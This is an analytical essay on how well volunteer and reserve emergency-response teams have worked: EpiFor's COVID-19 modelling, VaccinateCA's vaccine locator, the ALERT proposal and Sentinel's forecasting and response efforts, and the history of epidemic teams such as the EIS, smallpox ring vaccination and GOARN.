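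Voluntary changes in behaviour also complicate these estimates. School closures, for example, may have reduced infections partly by convincing parents that the situation was serious. The researchers tested whether unobserved factors like this could explain their results and found the results stable, but acknowledged that no such check could give certainty. They also could not separate the effect of closing schools from that of closing universities, because most countries closed both at almost the same time, and they warned against using the estimates to predict what would happen on reopening.

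According to Kulveit, civil servants in several governments used the paper, and it became one of the ten most discussed in the journal's history. Seth Flaxman and others who had worked on the Imperial study joined the team's next project, which is better evidence of the paper's standing among specialists. That project produced Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*. The first study was slow for an emergency response, though. A preprint had circulated earlier, but *Science* published the paper nine months after modelling began, when governments were already dealing with another wave.

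### Vaccine trials and advice in Czechia

In late spring 2020 EpiFor found that its forecasts could also help companies choose sites for vaccine trials. The last stage of a trial cannot finish until enough participants have caught the disease, because researchers need to compare infections in the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. At a site with twice the infection rate, this takes about half the time. Companies have to choose sites weeks or months ahead, so they need to know where the virus will be spreading once the trial is running, which depends heavily on what governments and the public do in the meantime.

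One large manufacturer invited EpiFor into its modelling consortium, and talks with another failed. Kulveit thinks this was an excellent opportunity given what was known then, but that it made little difference in the end because COVID-19 was so widespread that companies could find infections almost anywhere. His judgement that it made little difference is one of the more credible in his account, since he had an incentive to make the work sound important.

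Kulveit also advised the Czech government, mostly separately from EpiFor. In March 2020 he helped design a new contact-tracing system. He was later a key member of a small committee that designed PES, a system for adjusting the country's restrictions automatically as measures of risk rose or fell. He then helped create and run a Czech counterpart to Britain's scientific advisory group. The Czech group guided the government's efforts from March to June 2021.

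Most Czech journalists covering the pandemic followed Kulveit's Facebook page, and about half a million people, 5% of the population, read his most popular newspaper article. Probably few outsiders in any country had such access. It is much harder to say what the government did differently because of it, as Kulveit is bound by confidentiality. The fact that he helped design a system also does not show that ministers followed it or that it reduced infections.

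### Wasted, removed and unfunded work

EpiFor needed a record of government measures before it could study them, and dozens of effective altruists from many countries helped to compile one. EpiFor did not know that a team at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, five minutes' walk from FHI, was compiling the same thing. The two groups released their databases at almost the same time. The Blavatnik team had a hundred volunteers and a better website, so EpiFor abandoned its own. Kulveit later had doubts about this decision, because some of the Blavatnik team's design choices made its data very hard to use for modelling.

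The *Science* study then needed a third dataset, because Brauner and colleagues had tried several public databases and found gaps and incorrect dates. The study needed a small, accurate record of a few measures. Two researchers independently looked up every country, spending an average of 1.5 hours each per country. This first pass took about 123 hours for all 41 countries, or about three weeks of one person's working time. The researchers checked their entries against both of the earlier databases, and paid contractors entered everything again. Talking to the other teams would have saved some effort, but deciding first what the data were for might have saved more.

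The first preprint of the study also included a cost-benefit analysis. EpiFor had run an online survey that asked people, for instance, whether they would rather have bars closed for two weeks or a mask mandate for two months. The team could then compare how much each measure reduced transmission with how much people disliked it. Governments need both figures to judge whether a measure that reduces R by 13% is worth the burden it places on people.

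Reviewers had many possible objections, including the subjectivity of the answers and the use of economic methods in an epidemiology paper. The team removed the analysis to get the study published. It could have chosen a much less prestigious journal, but believed that the paper would then have had far less influence. The choice was defensible, but officials who read only the *Science* version missed half of what the team had set out to tell them. The Czech advisory body was more flexible, because its members could judge an analysis on its quality when a decision could not wait for peer review.

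By June 2020 EpiFor had estimates of what restrictions achieved and how winter would affect transmission, and forecasters who could predict when governments would act. It wanted to combine these in a dashboard that would warn Western countries of new waves about three months ahead. The team believed that $100,000 to $500,000 would have made it significantly more useful. One large funder outside the effective altruism movement agreed to pay, but Oxford could not accept the money in a way that let EpiFor hire superforecasters in time. The team then tried to route the grant through a charity, but the funder had to vet the charity first and considered this too slow and expensive for a gift of $100,000. No effective altruist funder provided the money instead.

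It is unclear whether the dashboard would have been worth the money. Three months' warning is valuable to a government that uses it, but the delay before the Welsh firebreak shows that ministers may be slow to act even on their own advisers' recommendations. Administrative failure also kept a team with a willing donor and staff already at work from spending $100,000, which is a strong argument for arranging emergency money in advance.

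### How VaccinateCA found the vaccines

VaccinateCA began in January 2021 with a much simpler task, finding out which pharmacies had COVID-19 vaccines. The fullest account is Works in Progress' *The story of VaccinateCA* (2022), an essay by Patrick McKenzie, the group's chief executive. Marginal Revolution's *The Story of VaccinateCA* (2022) praises the project highly but relies on McKenzie's essay, so it adds little independent support.

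The federal government shipped vaccine doses to states, which passed them to counties, which passed them to hospitals and pharmacies. Their computer systems did not connect, and officials often lost track of doses. In mid-January, California reported that it had administered only 27% of the doses it had received. Meanwhile, elderly people were making dozens of phone calls to find a dose.

McKenzie, an American technologist living in Japan, suggested on Twitter that someone build a website. About ten organisers met online and worked through the night. To find out whether they needed official access to stock data, McKenzie rang a pharmacy in San Francisco and asked whether a 65-year-old could get the vaccine, and the pharmacist told him. On the first day of calling, more than 70 volunteers made about 125 calls and found 24 places with doses.

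The method changed little after that. Callers asked for the pharmacist, who knew how many doses were in the freezer and who could have them, and the website showed the answer within minutes. According to Works in Progress, California had about 6,000 pharmacies and one call-centre worker could reach about 100 a day, so 60 workers could call every pharmacy daily, or 20 could do it every three days. Volunteers alone managed only a few hundred calls a day. A company then lent the group part of a call centre in Mexico for a few weeks, and five agents there brought the daily total to more than 500.

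Sometimes a call solved a problem directly. A pharmacist in San Bernardino told a caller that patients should book on the county's website. The caller had seen that the website did not list the pharmacy. None of the chain's 13 branches in the county had received any appointments. Officials corrected this within about half an hour, which released an estimated 500 doses. McKenzie had hoped to find many more errors this large but did not.

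VaccinateCA reached the most people through Google, which began showing the group's data in its search results and maps on 2 March. Google wrote that it otherwise had reliable information on only 127 sites in California, and that the data added about 5,000 more. It supplied this statement to help McKenzie raise money, so the statement is probably somewhat generous. But Google had compared several sources before choosing this one, and its decision to send its own users to these pharmacies is better evidence of the data's quality than its praise.

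VaccinateCA spent about $1.2 million, roughly half on staff and half on commercial call centres. It employed about ten people, and another ten or so volunteered almost full time. California's official booking system, My Turn, cost more than $50 million in 2021, though it also handled appointments, which VaccinateCA did not. In late April the group opened a national site. Notes written at the time by one of its engineers, *3 items tagged “vaccines”* (Willison, 2021), describe the national data as a mixture of existing datasets, online research and a huge number of phone calls.

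VaccinateCA also struggled to raise money. McKenzie put $20,000 of his savings on a prepaid card to cover the first bills, and later spent about half his time on fundraising. One potential funder put the group through weeks or months of applications, then declined because the group had always intended to close once its work was done and would leave no lasting institution.

### How many lives did VaccinateCA save?

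In *That time we accidentally created national healthcare infrastructure, with Dave Kasten*, an episode of his podcast Complex Systems, McKenzie says that the work "probably ended up saving a few thousand lives". Such figures are based on a rule of thumb in his essay that, early in the rollout, giving one person a dose one day sooner saved about 0.0001 lives on average, so 10,000 "dose-days" saved one life. McKenzie believes that the partnership with Google alone brought vaccinations forward by many millions of dose-days. By this rule, saving 3,000 lives would take 30 million dose-days, equivalent to 10 million people each getting a dose three days sooner.

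The rule cannot hold for everyone or for the whole period. Works in Progress itself puts an 85-year-old's risk of dying from COVID-19 at roughly 350 times an 18-year-old's. As vaccination moved from the oldest people to younger ones, each day gained prevented fewer deaths.

The number of dose-days is even less certain. Google is reluctant to publish how many people found vaccines through the data, and many of them would have found a dose soon anyway. And the information saves time overall only when doses would otherwise have stayed in the freezer. If a pharmacy would have used all its doses that day, sending it one more patient only changes who gets vaccinated. Many doses clearly did stay in freezers in January, but the share may have been quite different by March, when Google began using the data.

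The project may therefore have saved a few thousand lives, but the evidence for this is weak. It looks worthwhile even if the estimate is far too high. At $1.2 million, it cost $400 per life if it saved 3,000 people and $40,000 per life if it saved 30, which is still cheap compared with most ways of saving lives in a rich country. Neither figure includes the unpaid work of volunteers, some of whom might have done other useful things with their time.

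### Judging teams by their own reports

Through RAMP (Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic), the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, asked researchers from other fields to support the country's existing epidemic modellers. Volunteers worked on models and sifted new papers for the civil service. Because RAMP joined an existing advisory system, it didn't have to search for clients as EpiFor did. But this also makes its own contribution hard to isolate, because civil servants who ignored a bad paper might have done so without RAMP's help.

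Scientists often infer influence from the order of events. The University of Edinburgh's *COVID‑19 Modelling & Epidemiological Analysis* recounts how the university's modellers found that the Alpha variant was deadlier than early data had suggested. They published on a Monday, and the prime minister announced the same conclusion that Thursday. The analysis may have prompted the announcement, but the government had its own scientists and could have reached that conclusion without it.

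The leaders of EpiFor and VaccinateCA had stronger evidence than this, but they also had reasons to see their work favourably. Kulveit estimates that the efforts he describes made up between a "large portion" and a "majority" of what effective altruists achieved against COVID-19 in the first 18 months. He may be right, but his estimate deserves little weight because he was comparing his own projects with other people's, and he later proposed ALERT based partly on the experience.

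Teams that failed are mostly missing from the record, because few people write at length about short-lived projects. Rethink Priorities is an exception, having openly reported ending most of its COVID-19 work. VaccinateCA inspired similar projects in many other states, one of them run by a middle-school student, and several struggled with tired volunteers and very little money. Without knowing how many teams tried, one cannot say what a new team should expect to achieve.

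These teams' successes should be compared with the official response as it was, not with a well-organised one. Hadley, Rich and colleagues (2025) found in *How does policy modelling work in practice?* that health systems had been poorly prepared to use modelling and that many of the networks linking scientists to governments were themselves ad hoc. EpiFor and VaccinateCA did well partly because they arrived early in places where little else was working.

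It is more useful to compare the teams with what would have replaced them. Without EpiFor, governments would still have had the Blavatnik database and Imperial's estimate of the restrictions' combined effect, but several Pakistani governments might have had no comparable forecasts. Without VaccinateCA, Californians would have waited for the official systems to improve. My Turn began to show available appointments only in early March, and President Biden did not announce the national site, Vaccines.gov, until 4 May. Both teams probably made the most difference where no substitute was close to ready, which was the case for VaccinateCA for weeks or months.

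Researchers and the teams themselves could have gathered better evidence. VaccinateCA's data reached Google users in California before the group covered the whole country, so a researcher could have compared how quickly pharmacies in California and in similar states used their doses over the same weeks. EpiFor could have asked its clients to write down their plans before they saw a forecast.

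## What happened when ALERT and Sentinel tried to build such a team?

Kulveit and Leech designed ALERT to avoid the problems EpiFor had, above all its shortage of people who could both do research and manage it. ALERT was meant to have managers, training and a bank account ready before the next emergency, but it faded away before it was fully set up. Nuño Sempere then revived the idea on a smaller scale as Sentinel. Sentinel has published forecasts almost every week since mid-2024, but there appears to be no public record of its response team taking action in an emergency.

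### The April 2022 design

ALERT's 30 to 50 reservists, on call at two days' notice, would form teams of five to ten, each focused on one subject or kind of task. Jan_Kulveit and technicalities wanted experts in medicine, machine learning, weapons and international relations, as well as regulators, lawyers, hardware engineers and people who had led clinical trials. They admitted that these requirements were demanding. They expected to find recruits among academics, consultants and the self-employed, and especially hoped to recruit doctoral students, who can often change projects quickly if their supervisors agree.

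The dormant institution behind the reservists might consist of charities in the United States, the European Union and a third jurisdiction. It would keep more managers on call than it normally needed, to absorb newcomers. It would also keep a record of everyone the reservists knew in government, universities and funding bodies, because the two writers thought a team without such contacts would lack the credibility to influence policy. The yearly exercise would use an invented problem or a minor real one.

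The person watching for emergencies would activate the relevant team when a risk passed a set threshold. The proposal calls this threshold "relatively low" in one place and says in another that the bar for activation should be high. Leech's later examples suggest how both could be true. ALERT might have begun a minor investigation of Russia and Ukraine in December 2021, then expanded it into active forecasting of nuclear risk by the end of January. The investigation would have begun when the risk passed a low threshold, and the forecasting when it passed a higher one.

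### How ALERT faded

In October 2022 Leech reported that ALERT had seed funding, a board with expertise in biological risk and AI, and 50 candidate reservists. It had held 30 interviews and trials for director and other posts, and was far along in hiring the director. BlueDot, a company that tracks disease outbreaks, and the food-disaster charity ALLFED had offered to share their monitoring tools. But the board still had no geopolitics specialist, and its members were running everything themselves because ALERT had no staff.

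A little over a year later, Sempere asked for money to start again. Sentinel's own history says only that, after some initial attempts, the original proposal "failed to coalesce". Kulveit and Leech do not seem to have published an explanation, but Sempere gives some reasons in *ALERT*, a funding appeal on Manifund, a website where donors support small projects. He writes that several people had taken up the idea and each had given up "because of the vicissitudes of life". He adds that earlier versions had sought a large budget and failed to get it, and that large funders are slow to trust people.

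Joel Becker, one of the first donors to the revival, thought that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risk, had hesitated to back projects like ALERT because it wanted an exceptionally strong person in charge. He described his understanding as rough and probably somewhat misremembered, so this is weak evidence.

If Becker was roughly right, ALERT needed an outstanding director to attract money, and may have needed money to attract one. Leech guessed that, once the organisation was running, the director's job would be less than half-time in quiet periods and more than full-time in a crisis. Few people who could run such an organisation are free to work on those terms.

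Lack of interest seems a less likely explanation. Leech told Manifund's readers that he had personally verified "a great deal of demand" from organisations that wanted help and from volunteers. But as a founder, Leech is not the most neutral judge, and people can want a service without being willing to pay for it.

### Sempere's smaller version

Sempere had worked on EpiFor and co-founded Samotsvety, a group of forecasters that had won a major forecasting competition by a wide margin. He and a colleague, Misha Yagudin, used their early forecast of Russia's invasion of Ukraine to make about $19,000 on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Sempere was disappointed that they had not also helped more people leave Ukraine or Russia. He had also become less confident that anyone could forecast AI's effects years ahead, and more confident that good forecasters could spot a danger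 weeks or months ahead.

In late 2023 he proposed a cheaper, more casual version of ALERT. He asked a few donors for $20,000 to $50,000 each and said he would prefer not to set up an institution at first. Becker offered $5,000, and Leech and Isaak Freeman, who had both helped the original project, also contributed. According to the *Sentinel funding memo*, the appeal had brought in $10,000 by March 2024, and a private donor and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had provided another $85,000 by July.

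Sempere inherited very little from ALERT. ALERT sent its potential reservists a link to a new sign-up form rather than giving him its list, and according to Sentinel's history, "we lost a supermajority in the transition". Most of the list, which had been one of ALERT's main achievements in 2022, was gone within about two years. People who sign up for an exciting new project may well mean it at the time, but they have not yet rearranged their working lives around it.

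Sempere therefore looked for a different kind of reservist. Sentinel wanted "capable strays", independent people who preferably had no conventional job to leave. It also valued people who spoke several languages and could travel abroad at short notice. Such people are easier to call up than a hospital doctor or a government lawyer, but they are less likely to have the credentials and official contacts that Kulveit and Leech had considered essential. Sentinel gained speed partly by giving up the access that those credentials and contacts provide.

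The two projects also differed in how they made decisions. Nathaniel Cooke, an early collaborator, wanted Sentinel to decide things more democratically, while Sempere preferred to delegate quickly, and Cooke left. The new project used the name ALERT until Kulveit insisted on a different one.

### Forecasters and responders in one organisation

Sentinel combined a foresight team with a response team. For the foresight team, software searched about two million news items a week and used a language model to pick out the worrying ones. Forecasters discussed these, estimated probabilities and published weekly minutes, with a different forecaster in charge each week. If they considered the risk of a catastrophe high enough, they would alert the response team first and then the public, according to Sentinel's *Team*. They would keep supplying forecasts while the responders worked.

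By August 2024 the response team had ten listed members, including both founders and Leech, although one of the ten acted mainly as an adviser. Sempere and his co-founder, Rai Sur, then tried to raise enough money to work on Sentinel full time. The *Sentinel funding memo* offered donors three possible annual budgets:

| | Base | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' salaries | $130,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 |
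| Foresight team | $50,000 | $110,000 | $150,000 |
| Response team | $50,000 | $80,000 | $115,000 |
| Operations | $36,000 | $54,000 | $100,000 |
| Marketing | $0 | $25,000 | $35,000 |
| Engineering | $0 | $0 | $85,000 |
| Total, with 30% added for taxes, overheads and slack | $345,800 | $544,700 | $851,500 |
| Reservists to recruit | 20 | 30 | 40 |

(The items in the high budget actually come to $864,500 once the 30% is added, so the memo seems to contain a small mistake.)

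The response budget is less than $3,000 per reservist in all three versions. That could pay for some training and an occasional exercise, but not a retainer that would make it easier to turn down other work. Even the base budget came with a commitment to produce three reports on real interventions, which would be small if no large emergency occurred.

### The trial during Iran's attack on Israel

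The response team had its first real test in 2024, when Iran attacked Israel. The foresight team had warning of the attack a week ahead and again the day before. Sentinel convened part of the response team during and after the strikes. According to Sentinel's history, the organization learned how to gather people faster next time, but "it didn't result in actions taken".

A team of about nine can hardly be blamed for failing to influence a missile exchange between two states, and Leech had already doubted that outsiders could do much about conflicts between great powers. But Sentinel had wanted a response team partly because the warning about Ukraine went unused, and this time it had both a warning and a team and still did nothing with them. Gathering people faster would not have helped unless they had something useful to do.

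In an update to Manifund that year, Sempere said that the foresight team was "going great" and the response team was doing well, "but less so". He was much more confident that Sentinel could detect a Chinese invasion of Taiwan days or weeks ahead than that it could do anything about one. Later in 2024 a potential volunteer asked to see the team's procedures for responding quickly. Sur replied on Sentinel's fundraising page that there were no operational documents yet. The team had the published minutes and a Slack workspace where it could alert and coordinate people.

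### What the forecasters have produced

The foresight team has a much fuller record. According to the 2024 memo, it correctly anticipated that WHO would declare the mpox outbreak an international emergency. In November 2025, rai (Sur's name on the forum) and Sempere (2025) reported in *Sentinel* that five part-time forecasters were working for less than their market rate. The newsletter had grown from 552 to 3,936 subscribers in a year. It was free to read, and only 39 subscribers paid, contributing $26,100 a year in total.

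The quality of the forecasts is harder to measure. Sentinel reported a Brier score of 0.1777. A Brier score is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. But the score also depends on how hard the questions are. If 23% of the events happened, someone who always answered 23% would score about 0.177, the same as Sentinel. Sentinel's founders acknowledge that they do not know what to compare their score with. It is therefore much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than Samotsvety's competition results, where everyone answered the same questions.

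The weekly forecasts have continued in 2026. The 20 April edition of *Sentinel Global Risks Watch* (Sempere, 2026) gave a 14% chance that a cyberattack or series of attacks would cause more than $15 billion of damage within a year, with individual estimates from 5% to 25%. The war between the United States and Iran had largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, and the forecasters gave a 55% chance that ships would pass freely through it for more than a month by 3 November. Both questions are clear and have deadlines, so readers will be able to check the answers. Other questions in the same edition, such as who would win the US Senate, are less closely connected to global catastrophe.

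It is unclear how much the forecasts have changed what anyone does. JS Denain, who donated to Sentinel and read its minutes every week, wrote in 2024 that they had taught him interesting things but had not changed his decisions. He did expect that reading them would help him find out sooner if bird flu became dangerous enough to act on. Sentinel says its readers include people at the main AI companies and in the US government, but it doesn't describe any decision they made because of its work.

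### What became of the response team

rai and Sempere say that they "de-emphasized emergency response due to funding constraints" during 2025. Sentinel was then operating on about $300,000 a year, not far below the base budget of 2024, which had reserved $50,000 for the response team. By November 2025 it also had about $700,000 towards a planned budget of $1.6 million. This money partly covered leadership, software for monitoring AI, forecasting and publicity, but the founders had not yet funded emergency response. Shortage of money was therefore only part of the explanation. The founders also put other work first, which is understandable, since a newsletter attracts readers and donors every week and a response team has little to show in a quiet year.

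They now write about the reserve team in the past tense and consider the way they set it up too limiting. They proposed to replace it with four things:

- an alert system, at $130,000 to build it and run it for a year, which would send warnings by phone or message and ask volunteers about their skills when they sign up
- a head of emergency response, at $150,000 a year, who would write procedures, find partners and run drills
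- a fund of $100,000 that Sentinel could spend within 24 hours, for example on travel, protective equipment or sequencing a new pathogen
- three drills, at $45,000 in total

The fund and the head of emergency response would address problems that EpiFor and the Iran trial had exposed. The alert system is more doubtful. Sentinel could recruit far more people with it, since anyone could sign up without speaking to the founders, but most of them would be strangers to each other, unlike EpiFor's core members. ALERT had also shown how quickly a list of interested people could shrink.

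There appears to be no public record of the response team acting on an emergency in 2025 or the first half of 2026. Sentinel published roundups nearly every week until at least 15 June 2026, and judging by their headlines, none was about the response team. The team may have acted privately, though a charity raising money for emergency response would have good reason to mention it. There were emergencies for the team to consider. For example, the April 2026 roundup discussed reports that the closure of the Strait of Hormuz could leave millions of people hungry, because the region exports much fertiliser and fuel. Such a crisis would develop over months, leaving far more time to act than a missile attack does.

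### Sentinel's estimate of its own impact

rai and Sempere estimate that, with its full budget, Sentinel would avert 3.5 basis points of existential risk, with a range from 0.4 to 11. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, so the central estimate is a reduction of 0.035 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 2,900 of preventing an existential catastrophe.

They compare this with what the world could afford to pay. If $20 billion were available to prevent a 10% existential risk, that would allow up to $2 billion per percentage point, or $20 million per basis point. On a budget of $1.6 million, Sentinel's central estimate works out at roughly $460,000 per basis point, about 44 times better than that threshold. Even the lowest figure in the published range, 0.27 basis points per million dollars, works out at $3.7 million per basis point, which is about five times better.

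But such an estimate can easily be more than 44 times too high, because it multiplies several uncertain quantities together. Suppose existential risk really is 10%. To reduce it by 3.5 basis points, Sentinel would have to prevent 0.35% of all existential catastrophes. If half of them gave some warning, and Sentinel recognised half of those in time, it would have to prevent 1.4% of the ones it recognised. There is almost no evidence about what share it could prevent. If its warnings changed the outcome in one in 5,000 of these cases, instead of about one in 70, Sentinel would no longer pass the test.

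Saul Munn, a supporter who posted the 2024 memo on the forum, listed the questions that most affected his view of the project. The first was whether some larger commitment, such as a belief that very powerful AI will arrive soon or a concern for animals, outweighed everything Sentinel could do. The others, in order, were whether Sentinel could grow, whether it could prevent or reduce a catastrophe it had forecast, whether it could forecast one at all, and how likely such catastrophes were. Munn called the order extremely rough, but he ranked doubts about response above doubts about forecasting, which fits Sentinel's record.

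A lack of suitable emergencies is less of a problem. Samotsvety (2024) estimated a 23% chance that war would kill more than a million people in at least one of the following ten years, and a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would. Few disasters of that size would threaten humanity's survival, but a team could still save lives and gain experience by responding to them.

The founders have been fairly open about the estimate's weaknesses. In 2024 they called it a lower bound because it left out what other people could learn from the project. They also warned donors on Sentinel's fundraising page that people tend to be too optimistic about their own projects. The warning seems more important, because the estimate depends on a response capability that Sentinel had hardly begun to build.

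### Should a forecasting group also respond?

Some early sceptics told Sentinel to concentrate on foresight and leave the response to others. The strongest reason for doing so is probably that spotting a disease outbreak in the news and organising a response to it require very different skills, contacts and training. Health agencies already have field staff, and a good forecaster may help them more by warning them than by trying to do their work. Forecasters can also practise every week and find out how often they were right, whereas a small response team may wait years for a suitable emergency.

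The *Sentinel funding memo* gives three reasons for keeping the forecasters and the response team together. Working alongside the forecasters lets the team start sooner, and even one day may matter a lot. Emergency professionals outside Sentinel are used to earthquakes and volcanoes and may dismiss a more speculative danger, while governments are slow. And if the forecasters see one risk growing, Sentinel can recruit people with the right skills before the emergency begins. But the memo calls the response arm "unproven" and says the founders wanted to test it.

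Donors were divided too. Robert Cousineau gave mainly because of the response team. Denain thought the team was a riskier bet than the forecasts, but a sensible one, because he and the people around him tended to analyse too much and act too little. Jaime Sevilla was more cautious about rapid response but was willing to bet on Sempere. Becker worried that Sentinel would raise the alarm and nobody would respond.

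Becker's worry is a good argument for making sure that somebody will act, but that doesn't have to be Sentinel. The 2024 memo says that where a capable organisation exists, Sentinel's main job would be to get it to act sooner. This needs a few well-connected people and perhaps a small emergency fund, but not 20 to 40 reservists. The case for reservists depends on emergencies in which no capable organisation exists or is willing to act. VaccinateCA found such a gap without belonging to a forecasting group.

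The evidence so far favours the sceptics only slightly, because Sentinel never properly funded the alternative. Sentinel has also moved closer to the sceptics' position in practice. Its founders still believe that much of its impact depends on what happens after a warning, but they now describe their strategy as publishing good material that better-connected people will use.

### ALLFED and Dendritic

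ALLFED and Dendritic avoid part of this dispute by focusing on a narrower set of emergencies. ALLFED prepares for disasters that would cut off much of the world's food, whatever the cause. In a comment on the ALERT proposal, Haydn Belfield said he thought ALLFED had taken sensible steps towards a rapid response by making a plan, prioritising events and bringing in volunteers. Sentinel mentions ALLFED's preliminary plans for turning wood into edible food if something suddenly blocked much of the sunlight. Leech listed ALLFED among the organisations most like ALERT because it watched for emergencies and ran wargames, but said it lacked ALERT's dormant structure.

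ALLFED may not need such a team, because its researchers study food disasters in quiet years too. Their normal work adds to what they would know in an emergency, while a generalist reservist's normal job may add very little. But ALLFED has much less to offer in an emergency that leaves the food supply intact, and its plans for the very worst disasters cannot be fully tested until one happens.

Becker planned for his project, Dendritic, to put monitoring, alarms and emergency response "under one roof", but only for biological dangers. He took the idea from security operations centres, where a company's staff watch its computers for attacks and deal with any they find. He thought this arrangement would make an alarm less likely to go unanswered. He described Dendritic at the end of 2023, when it was still a plan, so his description is not evidence of how well it worked. He also disclosed that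 he was a friend of Sempere's and that their projects overlapped.

A biological team can plan its response to many kinds of warning in advance, including whom to ask for samples and which laboratory will test them. Sentinel covers threats from pandemics to invasions and AI, so its responders may have to work out a plan after the warning arrives. But a private biological team that detects an outbreak still has to persuade a hospital or health ministry to act, whereas a company can order its own staff to disconnect an infected computer.

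## What does the record of epidemic response teams show?

Epidemic teams have a much longer record than ALERT or Sentinel, because outbreaks are frequent and governments have been sending people to investigate them for generations. In 2014 WHO declared an international emergency more than four months after a laboratory identified Ebola in West Africa, and in 2026 it did so two days after a laboratory confirmed the outbreak in Congo. But in both years the virus had spread for about three months before anyone identified it.

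### How an outbreak team works

An outbreak team's work usually starts with a rumour. On 5 May 2026, WHO heard of a cluster of deadly illness in Ituri, a province in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Health workers were among the dead. Somebody has to visit the hospital, examine patients and send samples to a laboratory before anyone can tell what is causing the illness. In Ituri this took ten days, partly because the samples had to travel to Kinshasa, the capital, and because the most widely available tests in the country do not reliably detect Bundibugyo virus, the species of Ebola involved (Think Global Health, 2026).

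Meanwhile the team writes a case definition, a rule for deciding who counts as ill. A suspected case might be anyone in the area with a fever and unexplained bleeding, while a confirmed case needs a positive test. A broad definition misses fewer patients but fills isolation beds with people who have malaria. The team enters every case in a "line list", with one row per patient and columns for age, village, the date symptoms began and the likely source of infection. The team can use this list to work out where the outbreak is growing.

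The team also asks each patient whom they lived with or touched. It checks those people every day until they can no longer fall ill from that contact (21 days for Ebola) and isolates anyone who develops symptoms. It treats the patients, vaccinates the people around them if a vaccine exists, and arranges safe burials, because the bodies of Ebola victims are highly infectious. Throughout, it reports its counts to the health ministry, which must tell WHO about anything that might spread abroad.

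If the team finds a share q of new patients early, and isolating them prevents a fraction e of the infections they would have caused, the reproduction number falls from R to R(1 − qe). The outbreak shrinks if this number is below 1, which requires qe to be greater than 1 − 1/R. With R = 1.5 and e = 80%, the team has to find at least 42% of new patients early. If R is higher, it has to find a larger share.

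### The Epidemic Intelligence Service

The best-known training programme for this work is the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS). The US Communicable Disease Center, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), founded it in 1951. The Korean War had made Americans afraid of biological weapons, and the centre's chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir, used that fear to get funding for the programme. He argued that the country needed people who could recognise an attack, and that they could practise on natural outbreaks in the meantime.

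EIS recruits serve for two years. At first, they were mostly young doctors. After a course of a few weeks, they work at CDC or in a state health department, where they learn mainly by doing the job under supervision. States and foreign governments can ask CDC for help with an outbreak, and it often sends EIS officers. CDC answered more than 4,000 such requests between 1946 and 2005, or more than one a week. In 1955, when some children developed polio after vaccination, EIS officers helped trace the cases to one manufacturer's vaccine, so the country could keep using the others.

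The attack that Langmuir had planned for came fifty years later, in 2001, when someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. EIS officers investigated, although hardly any of them had seen a case of inhaled anthrax before. Langmuir had kept a team meant for a rare danger busy with common ones, which also gave him something to show Congress in years without an attack. Sentinel's response team had neither common dangers to work on nor results to show in quiet years.

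### Finding smallpox and vaccinating around it

In 1967 WHO began an intensified campaign against smallpox, which was then infecting perhaps 10 to 15 million people a year. It planned to vaccinate at least 80% of the population in affected countries and to investigate outbreaks at the same time. Mass vaccination had eliminated the disease from Europe and North America, but in India smallpox kept spreading even where official vaccination coverage was high, partly because vaccinators repeatedly reached the same accessible people.

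William Foege, a former EIS officer, had found an alternative in eastern Nigeria in December 1966, when he had too little vaccine for everyone. He used missionaries' short-wave radios to find out which villages had cases. His team then vaccinated people in those villages and in the places where patients' relatives and local traders were likely to carry the virus next. Within months smallpox had disappeared from the region, although about half the population had never received the vaccine.

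India adopted this method in 1973. Tens of thousands of health workers went from house to house looking for smallpox cases, and teams vaccinated the people around each one. India reported more than 180,000 cases in 1974, partly because the searches found outbreaks that nobody had counted before. India's last patient fell ill in May 1975. In October 1977, a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to catch smallpox naturally.

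The method suited smallpox unusually well. Almost every patient had an unmistakable rash, people seldom infected others before they felt ill, and no animal carried the virus. The vaccine could protect someone even a few days after exposure. Years of mass vaccination had also slowed the spread, so the teams did not have to stop it on their own.

Health workers later used this method, now called ring vaccination, against Ebola. *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026) credits it with containing an outbreak that began in eastern Congo in 2018, during an armed conflict. More than 300,000 people received an experimental vaccine. Even so, the outbreak lasted nearly two years and infected more than 3,400 people.

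### How WHO borrows experts from other institutions

Few countries can keep a specialist in every dangerous disease. WHO and some 60 institutions therefore founded the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network (GOARN) in 2000. *The Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network* (Mackenzie, Drury and colleagues, 2014) reports that earlier international responses had sometimes been chaotic and fragmented. GOARN now has more than 310 member institutions and networks, including universities, laboratories and national health agencies. A small support team in Geneva runs it.

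A deployment begins when a country asks for help or accepts an offer of it. WHO assesses what the response lacks and drafts a "request for assistance". The number and type of experts depend on the threat (Salmon and Effler, 2024, *Twenty-four years of response*). Member institutions then propose some of their staff, and WHO chooses whom to send, usually for a few weeks. The employer generally keeps paying the salary, while WHO covers travel and living costs.

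GOARN resembles the reserve that Jan_Kulveit and technicalities proposed for ALERT, but ALERT reservists might have had to work further outside their fields. A virologist on a GOARN mission does much the same work as at home, while an ALERT reservist might have had to leave a machine-learning laboratory to advise on a geomagnetic storm.

In its first 20 years, GOARN sent more than 2,300 experts to crises in 85 countries, according to UN Bonn's *Two Decades Tackling Global Health Emergencies Together*. That is about 115 a year. CDC made 842 deployments to 61 responses, more than any other body outside WHO, so the network has depended heavily on one American agency. In December 2021, 210 GOARN experts were supporting 41 countries and territories with COVID-19, or about five for each.

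Five good epidemiologists may be what a small country needs to interpret its first cases, but they cannot staff treatment centres or visit thousands of contacts. In West Africa, CDC alone sent more than 1,400 people in the first year, about as many as GOARN sends in 12 average years.

### Ebola in West Africa, 2014 to 2016

The West African Ebola epidemic probably began with a small boy who died in the Guinean village of Meliandou in December 2013. Doctors there had never knowingly treated Ebola, and its early symptoms resemble those of malaria and other common diseases. Guinea's health ministry heard of a mysterious illness in mid-March 2014. A laboratory in France identified Ebola on 21 March, and WHO announced the outbreak two days later.

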